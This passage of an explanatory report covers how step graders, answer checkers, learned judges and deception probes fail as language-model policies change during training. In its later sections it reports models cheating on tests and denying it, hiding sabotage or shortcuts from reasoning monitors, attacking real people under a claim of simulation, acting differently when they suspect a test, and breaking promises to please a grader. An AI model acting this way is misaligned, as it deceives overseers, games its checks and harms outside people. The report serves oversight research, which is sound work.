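Here $K$ is the number of steps, $z_i$ is 1 if step $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $r_i$ is the grader's probability that the step is right, given the prompt and the earlier steps. If the labels for three steps are right, right and wrong, and the grader's probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the loss is 1.24. The third step contributes 0.92 of that.

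Mathematicians can label the steps, but they are slow and expensive. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the common substitute, which is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step. The step's label is the share of those continuations that reach the known answer.

This label depends on the model that finishes the solutions. Take the earlier mistake of expanding $3(x-4)=15$ as $3x+12=15$. A model that rarely rechecks its work might reach the right answer in one continuation out of eight, for a label of 0.125. A reasoning model that usually notices the slip might reach it in seven, giving the same wrong step a label of 0.875. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Hard2Verify*, that these graders measure whether a step could lead to a correct final answer rather than whether the step is correct.

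A step's label changes with the policy, so old labels can be wrong even for steps the grader has seen before. This makes the problem worse than ordinary covariate shift, in which only the inputs change. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes that labels from sampling do not generalise beyond the policy that produced the samples, and that human labels avoid this problem but cost more.

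Some newer methods train a grader without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the grader writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward depends only on the verdict, yet its step labels improve too, presumably because finding the faulty step helps it reach the right verdict. But if the verdict concerns only the final answer, the reward does little to teach the grader to flag a faulty step that leaves the answer correct.

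### Graders on stronger models' work

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders on solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were frontier models in 2025. The problems came from recent olympiads and similar competitions, and most asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake, or used a result without enough justification.

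The main measure combines the share of correct cases that a grader accepts, $a$, with the share of incorrect cases that it catches, $b$:

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A grader that accepts everything scores zero. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a step grader with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3 at finding the first mistake on ProcessBench, an older benchmark whose solutions came from weaker models. It scored 37.3 on the new solutions.

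It is unclear how much of the fall is due to unfamiliar writers, because the problems were also harder and far more of them were open-ended. The open-ended problems matter a great deal for this type of grader, since a proof has no final answer for a step to lead to. A cleaner test would have weak and strong models solve the same problems.

The weak graders failed by marking nearly every step as correct. Judging from their scores on single steps, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones, while the Qwen grader accepted about 90% and caught about 22%. A strong model's wrong steps probably look much like correct ones, without the obvious slips that a grader could learn to spot from weaker models' work.

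Graders can succeed on strong models' solutions. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first mistake and 85.8 at judging single steps, although it had written some of the solutions itself. It could also reason at length before answering, whereas a process reward model only outputs a score.

Judging proofs was still difficult in 2026. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested models on whether they could judge the validity of proofs written by other models, and the strongest mostly scored between 60 and 65 on the same kind of measure. They were better at accepting valid proofs than at rejecting invalid ones, and some reached the right verdict but gave a wrong or incomplete reason. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reported a better result: a model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid proofs in a set of 21. With only ten invalid proofs,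 the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The paper also tested an agent that checked each proof step by step. Some of its failures occurred because it lacked the conventions of a specialised field, where certain objects have unstated properties.

These tests use fixed sets of solutions, so they do not show what happens when a policy trains against a grader. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that policies quickly learned to exploit a step grader trained on true labels. They also exploited a grader trained without labels, but less often and less severely. Accurate labels therefore do not guarantee that a grader will resist exploitation.

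### What a correct answer leaves unchecked

A checker that matches final answers avoids many of these problems because the answer key stays the same however the model's solutions change, but it doesn't check the reasoning that led to the answer.

An answer key can accept a solution with faulty working. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. If a model did the same, reinforcement learning against the answer key would make the method more likely, although it fails for nearly every other fraction. Working can also be mostly right and still fail as a whole. In Pandit and colleagues' data, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no wrong step. An answer key covers only the final answer, so it cannot measure how many steps are correct or whether a whole solution is free of errors.

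Adding a reward for correct steps can help. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compared mixtures of step rewards and final-answer rewards. It found that checking the steps reduced faulty working and the use of shortcuts, and made improvement more reliable on problems longer than those in training. The paper recommends step rewards only if the step labels are high quality, which is hard to guarantee on difficult proofs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a more cautious design for code that rewards good reasoning only if the final program is correct.

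**Incomplete tests.** Unit tests can accept a wrong program, like the Fibonacci function with three hard-coded values. How much this matters depends on how often the model succeeds. Let $p$ be the share of its programs that are right and $f$ the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. If every right program passes, the share of accepted programs that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The table assumes that 5% of wrong programs pass.

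| Programs that are right | Accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Tests that work well on easy problems would therefore mostly reward wrong programs on the hardest ones, where developers most want to reward a rare success. The 5% can also rise during training, because the tests stay fixed while the policy learns which wrong programs pass.

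Models can reach the required result in ways the task's designers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave cybersecurity tasks to five frontier models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A configuration error made one task impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

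AISI used a monitor to count the cheating, and it treats the counts as lower bounds. To estimate how much the monitor missed, the researchers ran it on cheating that people had already identified. That estimate could be too low if the undiscovered cheating differs from the cheating people found, which is the same distribution problem the grader has.

A reasoning model's written reasoning is useful to an overseer only if it is related to how the model reached its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reading this reasoning is a valuable but imperfect, and possibly fragile, way to catch an intention to misbehave. It also asks developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

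Some models can now solve fairly hard mathematics problems without writing any steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reports that AISI measured how hard a problem each model could solve this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. On problems within that range, the written steps that a monitor reads may not have been needed for the answer.

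AISI also compared private reasoning with visible output in tests where a model's record already contained reasoning about sabotage. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage in private but presented its work as harmless in 65% of the cases where it continued the sabotage. The figure was 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models, and AISI does not know what caused the difference. The reasoning revealed more than the output in these cases, which is a good reason to read it.

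The written reasons can also be bad. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, a later model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the stated reasons would have misjudged what the model was prepared to do.

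### A penalty on written reasoning

Penalising a model for describing a shortcut in its reasoning can teach it to stop describing shortcuts without teaching it to stop taking them.

Suppose a checker accepts every shortcut, honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the model loses half a point for mentioning a shortcut. Honest work then earns 0.6 points on average, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5, and one it doesn't mention earns 1. The penalty makes mentioned shortcuts score lower than honest work, but unmentioned shortcuts still score highest.

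In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26% more frequent.

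If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to those features, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the change. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

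This shift is harder for the monitor to handle than a change of style, because more examples of the new reasoning would not help much if the reasoning no longer contains the evidence. The monitor would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the solutions or the model's actions.

### When a better policy makes a good grader look bad

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a grader's test score can collapse because the policy has improved, even if nothing is wrong with the grader. This complicates a natural way for developers to check whether a grader still works after the policy changes, which is to test it on the policy's latest outputs and retrain it if its score drops.

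Their argument concerns tasks with more than one requirement. Suppose an answer succeeds only if it meets two conditions, $F$ and $M$. In their mathematics example, $F$ is that the final answer appears in a box, as instructed, and $M$ covers the rest of the target, which we can simplify to the answer being correct. A format grader is meant to judge only $F$, but the audit compares its scores with overall success.

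The audit's measure is the AUC, which is the chance that the grader gives a random success a higher score than a random failure, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Let $q$ be the share of failures that meet condition $F$. The formula follows from considering which kind of failure the audit draws:

- With probability $1-q$, the failure breaks condition $F$. Let $A_{\text{own}}$ be the chance that the grader ranks the success above it. This is the grader's actual job.
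- With probability $q$, the failure meets condition $F$ and fails only on $M$. Let $A_{\text{cross}}$ be the chance that the grader ranks the success above this one. Nobody designed the grader to do this.

The overall score is the weighted average of the two:

$$A=(1-q)A_{\text{own}}+q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

A perfect checker for $F$ gives 1 to every answer that meets the condition and 0 to every answer that doesn't. It ranks every success above every failure of the first kind, so $A_{\text{own}}=1$. It gives the same score to successes and to failures of the second kind, so every comparison is a tie and $A_{\text{cross}}=1/2$. Its overall score is therefore

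$$(1-q)\times1+q\times\tfrac12=1-\tfrac q2$$

As the policy learns the format, nearly all of its remaining failures become boxed answers with the wrong number. Then $q$ approaches 1, and the perfect checker's score approaches 0.5, the same as guessing.

Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, with a Qwen2.5 model before and after DPO. The first three rows below give their average rates as counts per 1,000 answers.

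| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful answers | 302 | 647 |
| Boxed answers that failed | 118 | 333 |
| Answers without a box | 580 | 20 |
| Share of failures with a box, $q$ | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Grader's score on its own kind of failure, $A_{\text{own}}$ | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Grader's score on other failures, $A_{\text{cross}}$ | 0.507 | 0.489 |
| Grader's overall score | 0.919 | 0.506 |
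| Perfect checker's overall score | 0.922 | 0.519 |

The counts imply values of $q$ close to the paper's, which are averages over separate pools of answers. The model's success rate more than doubled, and the grader still caught missing boxes almost perfectly. The grader's overall score fell from 0.919 to 0.506 because very few missing boxes were left to catch.

By then, the overall score contained no information about how accurately the grader did its own job of judging missing boxes. With $q=0.96$, missing boxes account for only 0.04 of the score, so a grader that was always wrong about them could reach 0.506 by doing slightly better than chance on the other failures. More generally, when $q$ is at least $A$ and at least $1-A$, any value of $A_{\text{own}}$ from 0 to 1 is consistent with the overall score $A$.

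The audit can even rank a worse grader above a perfect one. In an engine-design task, a learned grader for whether a design was feasible had an $A_{\text{own}}$ of 0.966 and an $A_{\text{cross}}$ of 0.519. A perfect checker has 1 and 0.5, so it is 0.034 ahead on one part and 0.019 behind on the other. The two overall scores are equal when

$$q=\frac{0.034}{0.034+0.019}=0.64$$

Above that value, the learned grader scores higher than the perfect checker. In the actual outputs $q$ was 0.97, and the learned grader scored 0.532 against the perfect checker's 0.515. A developer who kept whichever grader had the higher overall score would be selecting for information about the other condition. A grader that predicts overall success would get the highest possible overall score, but that is a different task. This reversal did not happen on GSM8K, because the format grader did slightly worse than chance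 on the other failures.

### Why retraining on fresh outputs can do harm

A developer who believed the falling score might retrain the grader on the improved policy's outputs. This is risky for two reasons. If the labels record overall success, the grader learns to predict that instead of condition $F$. Even if the labels record $F$ correctly, the new outputs may contain too few violations for the grader to learn what counts as one.

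Cieślak and Łubiński tested both problems on programs that had to process heart recordings within limits on delay, processor cycles and memory. Llama and Phi models wrote the programs, and the grader judged whether each one met the limits. After preference training, violations disappeared from every usable pool of Llama outputs and from about two thirds of the Phi pools. The researchers then retrained two types of grader, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. The table shows how well each retrained grader ranked programs that met the limits above those that didn't, on outputs from before the policy's training.

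| Data for retraining | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New outputs, labels for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New outputs, labels for the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| New and old outputs, labels for the limits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Labels for overall success damaged the grader every time. Correct labels prevented most of the damage, but the Llama tree grader still fell to 0.765. Adding the same number of old outputs, which included violations, prevented all of the damage.

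The graders retrained on overall success also did worse on programs by Gemma, a model whose outputs they had not been trained on, scoring between 0.49 and 0.71. When the researchers used these graders to choose programs from sets of 16, more of the chosen programs broke the limits.

They also calculated the effect of a rule that retrained a grader on overall success whenever its score had dropped by 0.05. The rule would have retrained all four graders, although each was still perfect. Their average ranking score would have fallen from 1.000 to 0.719, and the share of chosen programs that broke the limits would have risen from 14.8% to 17.9%. Some violations were unavoidable because some sets contained no program within the limits.

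The fix is to keep old failures in the training data and to test the grader on the kind of failure it is meant to detect. In a smaller text experiment, a grader meant to detect annoyance in online comments scored 0.545 when only eight examples of annoyance remained in its training data. Adding 80 random examples raised the score to 0.550, while adding 80 that showed annoyance raised it to 0.606.

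Testing on the grader's own failures gets expensive if the policy rarely produces them. With $q=0.96$, a developer would have to inspect about 2,500 failed answers to find 100 without a box. It is cheaper to take stored failures of both kinds and build two test sets with known proportions. If $q$ is 0.2 in one set and 0.8 in the other, and the overall scores are $A_1$ and $A_2$, then

$$A_{\text{own}}=\frac{0.8A_1-0.2A_2}{0.6}$$

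The format grader would score about 0.894 and 0.590 on these sets, and we can recover its true value of 0.995 from those scores. This works only if each kind of failure looks the same in both sets, so mixing outputs from different versions of the policy could bias the result.

A policy can often improve by training only on its latest outputs, because it has to produce good answers. But a grader has to recognise bad ones, including those that the current policy no longer writes but that a different model or an unusual prompt might bring back. It therefore seems to need data that accumulates from round to round, as in DAgger.

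The formula is exact, but the evidence about retraining is narrow. Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a grader as large as a language model, and the heart-recording study used one benchmark and a condition that a program can compute exactly. One of their six advance predictions also failed, because retraining did not reliably raise the score that had prompted it. They claim only that the parts of this loop are common, not that any developer runs this exact loop. A falling score is also not always harmless. In another of their tests, an optimiser exploited the grader, which rated designs as almost certainly feasible when only 1.8% of them were. The overall score alone is not enough to tell this apart from a healthy grader scoring a better policy.

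### Models that suspect a test

Tests of a model's behaviour have the same problem if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Let $t$ be the share of test episodes in which it suspects one, $m_s$ its rate of misbehaviour in those episodes, and $m_n$ its rate in the others. The rate that the evaluator measures is

$$t\,m_s+(1-t)\,m_n$$

凤凰网 reports that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. With $t=0.96$, a measured misbehaviour rate of 0.5% would be consistent with any value from 0 to 12.5% for $m_n$, the rate in the remaining episodes. If the model seldom suspected a test in ordinary use, it could misbehave there many times as often as the evaluator measured.

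This is a worst case, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it, and may behave the same way regardless. An evaluator could look at the other 4% of episodes separately, but 1,000 episodes would include only 40 of them, and those might be unusual in other ways. A model might also suspect a test without writing that down.

How far suspicion of being tested changes behaviour matters most, but there is little evidence on this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own figures for the same model. Anthropic's investigators found signs that the model treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the model behaved better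 or worse as a result, or by how much.

One remedy, in the spirit of DAgger, is to make tests resemble real use. AISI built a test environment that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than in the standard version of the tool it was based on. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents the institute's methods, which include measuring whether models can tell tests from real use. The problem may still grow. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

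If a model behaves well while it suspects a test, the evaluator learns little about what it would do otherwise. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 had described its targets as part of a simulation when they were real people.

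## Learned judges of subjective behaviour

Tone, advice, flattery and character have no answer key, so developers assess them with learned judges trained on people's opinions. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not attack strangers' computers, but people agree much less about how blunt it should be with a nervous student or how much sympathy belongs in a reply about a lost job.

Such a judge can become unreliable when the model starts to write answers unlike those in the judge's training data. This is covariate shift, because the right verdict on each answer stays the same, and it can affect any learned judge, including one that grades proofs. The standard may also differ between people or change over time, and the model's behaviour may change what its raters approve of. These problems are not covariate shift, and they arise mainly where people's approval is the standard.

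### How far a judge's error can grow

The limit on a step grader's error rate applies to any learned judge, and it takes one line to derive. Let $e(y)$ be the judge's error on an answer $y$, such as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of answers in the judge's training data, $\varepsilon$ the judge's average error there, and $\pi$ the policy it now has to judge. If $C$ is the largest value of the density ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, then

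$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y)=\sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y)\;\le\;C\sum_y \mu(y)\,e(y)=C\varepsilon$$

The left side is the judge's average error on the new policy's answers.

In best-of-$n$ selection, the judge picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers sampled from the model. The chance that a given answer appears among the $n$ samples is at most $n$ times its usual probability, so the density ratio between selected answers and ordinary samples is at most $n$. If the judge is wrong on 2% of ordinary samples, the upper bound on its error rate for selected answers reaches 100% at $n=50$.

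The true worst case is a little better. It occurs when every answer the judge gets wrong scores higher than every answer it gets right. Selection then fails whenever at least one of the $n$ attempts is misjudged, which happens with probability $1-0.98^n$.

| Answers to choose from | Limit $n\varepsilon$ | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 16 | 32% | 27.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 63.6% |
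| 200 | 100% | 98.2% |

If the judge's errors fell on low-scoring answers instead, selection would make them rarer. The average error rate does not show which case applies.

Training against the judge can raise the ratio much further. The ideal policy under a divergence penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, an answer can become up to about 22,000 times as common, so the limit is uninformative unless the judge errs less than once in 22,000 answers. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this as covariate shift in which each answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward.

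Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a related result for a judge that gives numerical scores. Let $\varepsilon^2$ now be the average squared gap between the judge's score and the true reward, measured on the base model's answers. Let $R$ be the highest possible reward and $C^*$ the largest density ratio between a good target policy and the base model. If $n$ is at least $C^*$, best-of-$n$ falls short of the target by at most, ignoring constants,

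$$R\,e^{-n/C^*}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term falls as $n$ grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second rises, because rare answers that the judge overrates are also more likely to be among them. With $R=1$, $C^*=10$ and $\varepsilon^2=0.0001$, the total is 0.40 at $n=10$, 0.08 at $n=40$ and 0.32 at $n=1{,}000$.

When a learned reward model chose among solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues saw this same rise and fall in accuracy as $n$ grew. The problems had exact answers, so the decline came from the learned judge and not from subjectivity in the task. Their alternative selection rule keeps the density ratio roughly proportional to $1/\beta$. With the same scores and $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is at most 11. The rule's guarantee does not worsen as $n$ grows.

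An exact checker's error $e(y)$ is zero on every answer, including answers that nobody has seen, so every term in the sum is zero whatever the density ratio. A low average error on a sample is a much weaker guarantee, because the errors may be on the very answers that training makes more likely. Unit tests that accept some wrong programs also have errors, so the limit applies to them as it does to a judge.

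### Scores that rise while quality falls

The decline in true quality under heavy optimisation is called reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-$n$, it followed the formula

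$$d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the selected answers' KL divergence from the original policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the smaller reward model and its data. If $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, true quality peaks at a score of 1 when $n$ is about 148 and drops to 0.66 by $n=60{,}000$. The researchers chose the formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, $d\,(a-b\log d)$.

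Random noise in the judge does not easily explain the fall. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in score is then real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never drops. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution, or that optimisation exploits some other flaw in the judge. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

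DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results can follow the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that DPO and similar methods got worse as the policy moved further from its starting point, often before completing one pass through the training data.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case in legal reasoning where the score used for training rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the training score averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit.

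A judge's flaw can also involve the style of an answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Apologies might appear in good answers in the training data, but a policy can add one to any answer.

Language models' tendency to rate their own style higher, which Li and Khashabi acknowledge in their judge, could grow in the same way. Suppose the judge adds 0.2 to the reward of any answer in its own style. This has no effect on a comparison when both answers have that style or neither does. When only one has it, the judge prefers that answer 55% of the time, even if the two are otherwise equal. A test set in a single style would not reveal this bias, and training would then push the policy towards the judge's style.

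### When people disagree

These measurements assume that every answer has a true score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether one exists when people only ever compare pairs. Suppose three people rank a candid, a comforting and a practical reply to someone whose business has failed:

| | Favourite | Middle | Last |
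|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Candid | Comforting | Practical |
| Ben | Comforting | Practical | Candid |
| Chloe | Practical | Candid | Comforting |

Two of the three people prefer the candid reply to the comforting one, two prefer the comforting reply to the practical one, and two prefer the practical reply to the candid one. The group's preferences are therefore intransitive, although each person's ranking is consistent, and no set of scores can reproduce them. The Bradley–Terry model fits them best by giving all three replies the same score. It then predicts that the majority's choice in each pair will be preferred 50% of the time, when the true figure is 67%. More data would not reduce this error, which exists before the policy has changed.

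Repeated training can also lead back to the original behaviour. Two of the three people prefer a candid model to a comforting one, two prefer a practical model to the candid one, and two prefer a comforting model to the practical one. After these three updates the developer has a comforting model again, even though each update won 67% of its comparisons with the model before it.

To get around the missing scores, Sriraman and Block measure only how often the judge picks the wrong winner from a pair of typical answers. A judge whose scores were exactly twice the true ones would have a large squared error but zero error by their measure, because it would always choose correctly. By this standard, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ achieves the best possible win rate, but a large $n$ still lets the policy exploit the judge. Their theorems assume an underlying ranking of the answers, so they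 don't cover a circle like the one above.

If a consistent 60% of people want candour and 40% want comfort, any judge that gives one verdict for everyone will still be wrong for at least 40% of them. DPO can then exaggerate the majority's lead, as in the example of story styles. With $\beta=0.1$, a model that began by offering candour and comfort equally often would end up offering comfort less than 2% of the time.

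### When the standard moves

A change of standard adds a separate term to the density-ratio limit. Let $\delta$ be the share of the policy's answers on which the old and new standards give different verdicts. If the judge is wrong by the new standard, either it was wrong by the old one or the two standards differ on that answer. Its error is therefore at most

$$C\varepsilon+\delta$$

With a 2% error rate, best-of-5 selection and a $\delta$ of 15%, the limit is 25%. More labels under the old standard can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$. Checkable tasks can have the same problem, since an update to a software library can change which programs work, but a developer can rewrite the tests.

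*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers changes in the state of the raters themselves. If such a change shifts the reward difference between two answers by $\Delta r$, the ideal policy's relative odds of giving those answers change by a factor of

$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy, the same role that $\beta$ plays in DPO. Real training may move the odds by a different amount.

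The same arithmetic shows how user feedback can produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Suppose that when two replies are equally good but only one agrees with the user, users choose that one 55% of the time. That is a reward difference of $\log(0.55/0.45)\approx0.20$. With $\lambda=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4, so a model that agreed with its users half the time would now agree 88% of the time. This happens even though the reward model predicts the users' choices exactly, because what users choose in the moment is a poor measure of what helps them.

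The raters' taste may then follow the model. Suppose that people who see flattering replies half the time prefer flattery 50% of the time, and that every extra ten percentage points of flattery they see raises that figure by two points. Each round, the developer collects new labels and trains again from a model that flatters half the time, with $\lambda=0.1$. If the raters have been using a model that flatters 60% of the time, they prefer flattery 52% of the time, and the next model flatters 69% of the time. Over the following three rounds, the rate of flattery rises to 82%, 93% and 97%. If the raters had started with a model that flattered 40% of the time, the rate would have dropped to 3% over the same four rounds.

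In this example, the reward model is perfect in every round and its labels are always fresh, so covariate shift does not affect the result. The final behaviour still depends on what the raters happened to see first.

Not every such change is harmful. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats tutoring as a separate kind of task because success depends on how the tutor's replies affect the student's later behaviour. A good tutor should change what a student considers a good explanation. Comparing two replies cannot settle whether a change in approval is learning or manipulation, because that is a judgement about values.

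Sycophancy is also hard to label. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, first counted an answer as sycophantic if agreement rose after the user gave an opinion. This included many answers that had probably changed at random. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, 46% were unstable in the category where a model judged a message differently because it appeared to be the model's own. A judge trained on the first set of labels would have learned partly from noise.

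### Models that follow the grader

A model may also learn to do whatever it believes a grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves the same as one that shares the developer's aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what models believed about their graders.

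They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the roles were reversed. None of the documents described how models behaved. The measure is

$$\big(\text{rate when the grader wants it}\big)-\big(\text{rate when the leadership wants it}\big)$$

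A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the grader has a positive gap. The experiment needed two conflicting authorities because, in early trials, models that learned about only one authority assumed the others agreed with it.

Several of the behaviours were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks for text in code. The researchers tested four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

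The researchers then tested honesty by having a model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete the task.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise |
| Late | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it learned from any of the documents. Believing that the grader wanted completion therefore barely changed its behaviour, while believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep the promise.

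Models that had learned to cheat on tests were even more sensitive to the grader's preference. On one coding style, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards that preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to exploit its rewards shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5 and its reward-exploiting version, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. The method has limits, since a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

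A more accurate judge cannot fix this problem because, as with models that suspect a test, even a perfect judge reveals little about what the model does when it believes no one is grading. The results also suggest that training on tasks with clear success criteria can affect behaviour on questions of taste. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, because pleasing the grader earns high rewards on almost any task.

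### Detectors that read activations

One alternative to judging the text is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activations, as Yuan and colleagues did. A probe can estimate, for example, whether an answer is deceptive. Probes also have a training distribution, and it matters who wrote the text in it.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes to decide which answers needed an expensive, reliable rater. The rest went to a simulated cheap rater that chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time. With probes set to catch 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion.

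In these runs, the researchers trained the probes on external text and applied them to external text. When they applied such a probe to a model's own answers, it produced far more false alarms. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it flagged more than half of truthful answers at high detection rates. For a 70-billion-parameter model, training the probe on the model's own answers mostly removed the problem. Using the same kind of text for training and evaluation mattered more than where the text came from, since the probes that used external text for both were the most accurate.

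Probes' performance fell by a similar amount when they were moved to a new dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues report the share of honest answers that each probe flagged as lies when it caught 90% of actual lies. The last column is calculated for a model that lies in 5% of its answers.

| Probe's training data | Model | Honest answers flagged | Flagged answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | Llama | 0.3% | 94% |
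| Pressure to lie (MASK) | Llama | 3.7% | 56% |
| Simple true and false facts | Llama | 14% | 25% |
| Pressure to lie (MASK) | Qwen | 43% or more | 10% or less |

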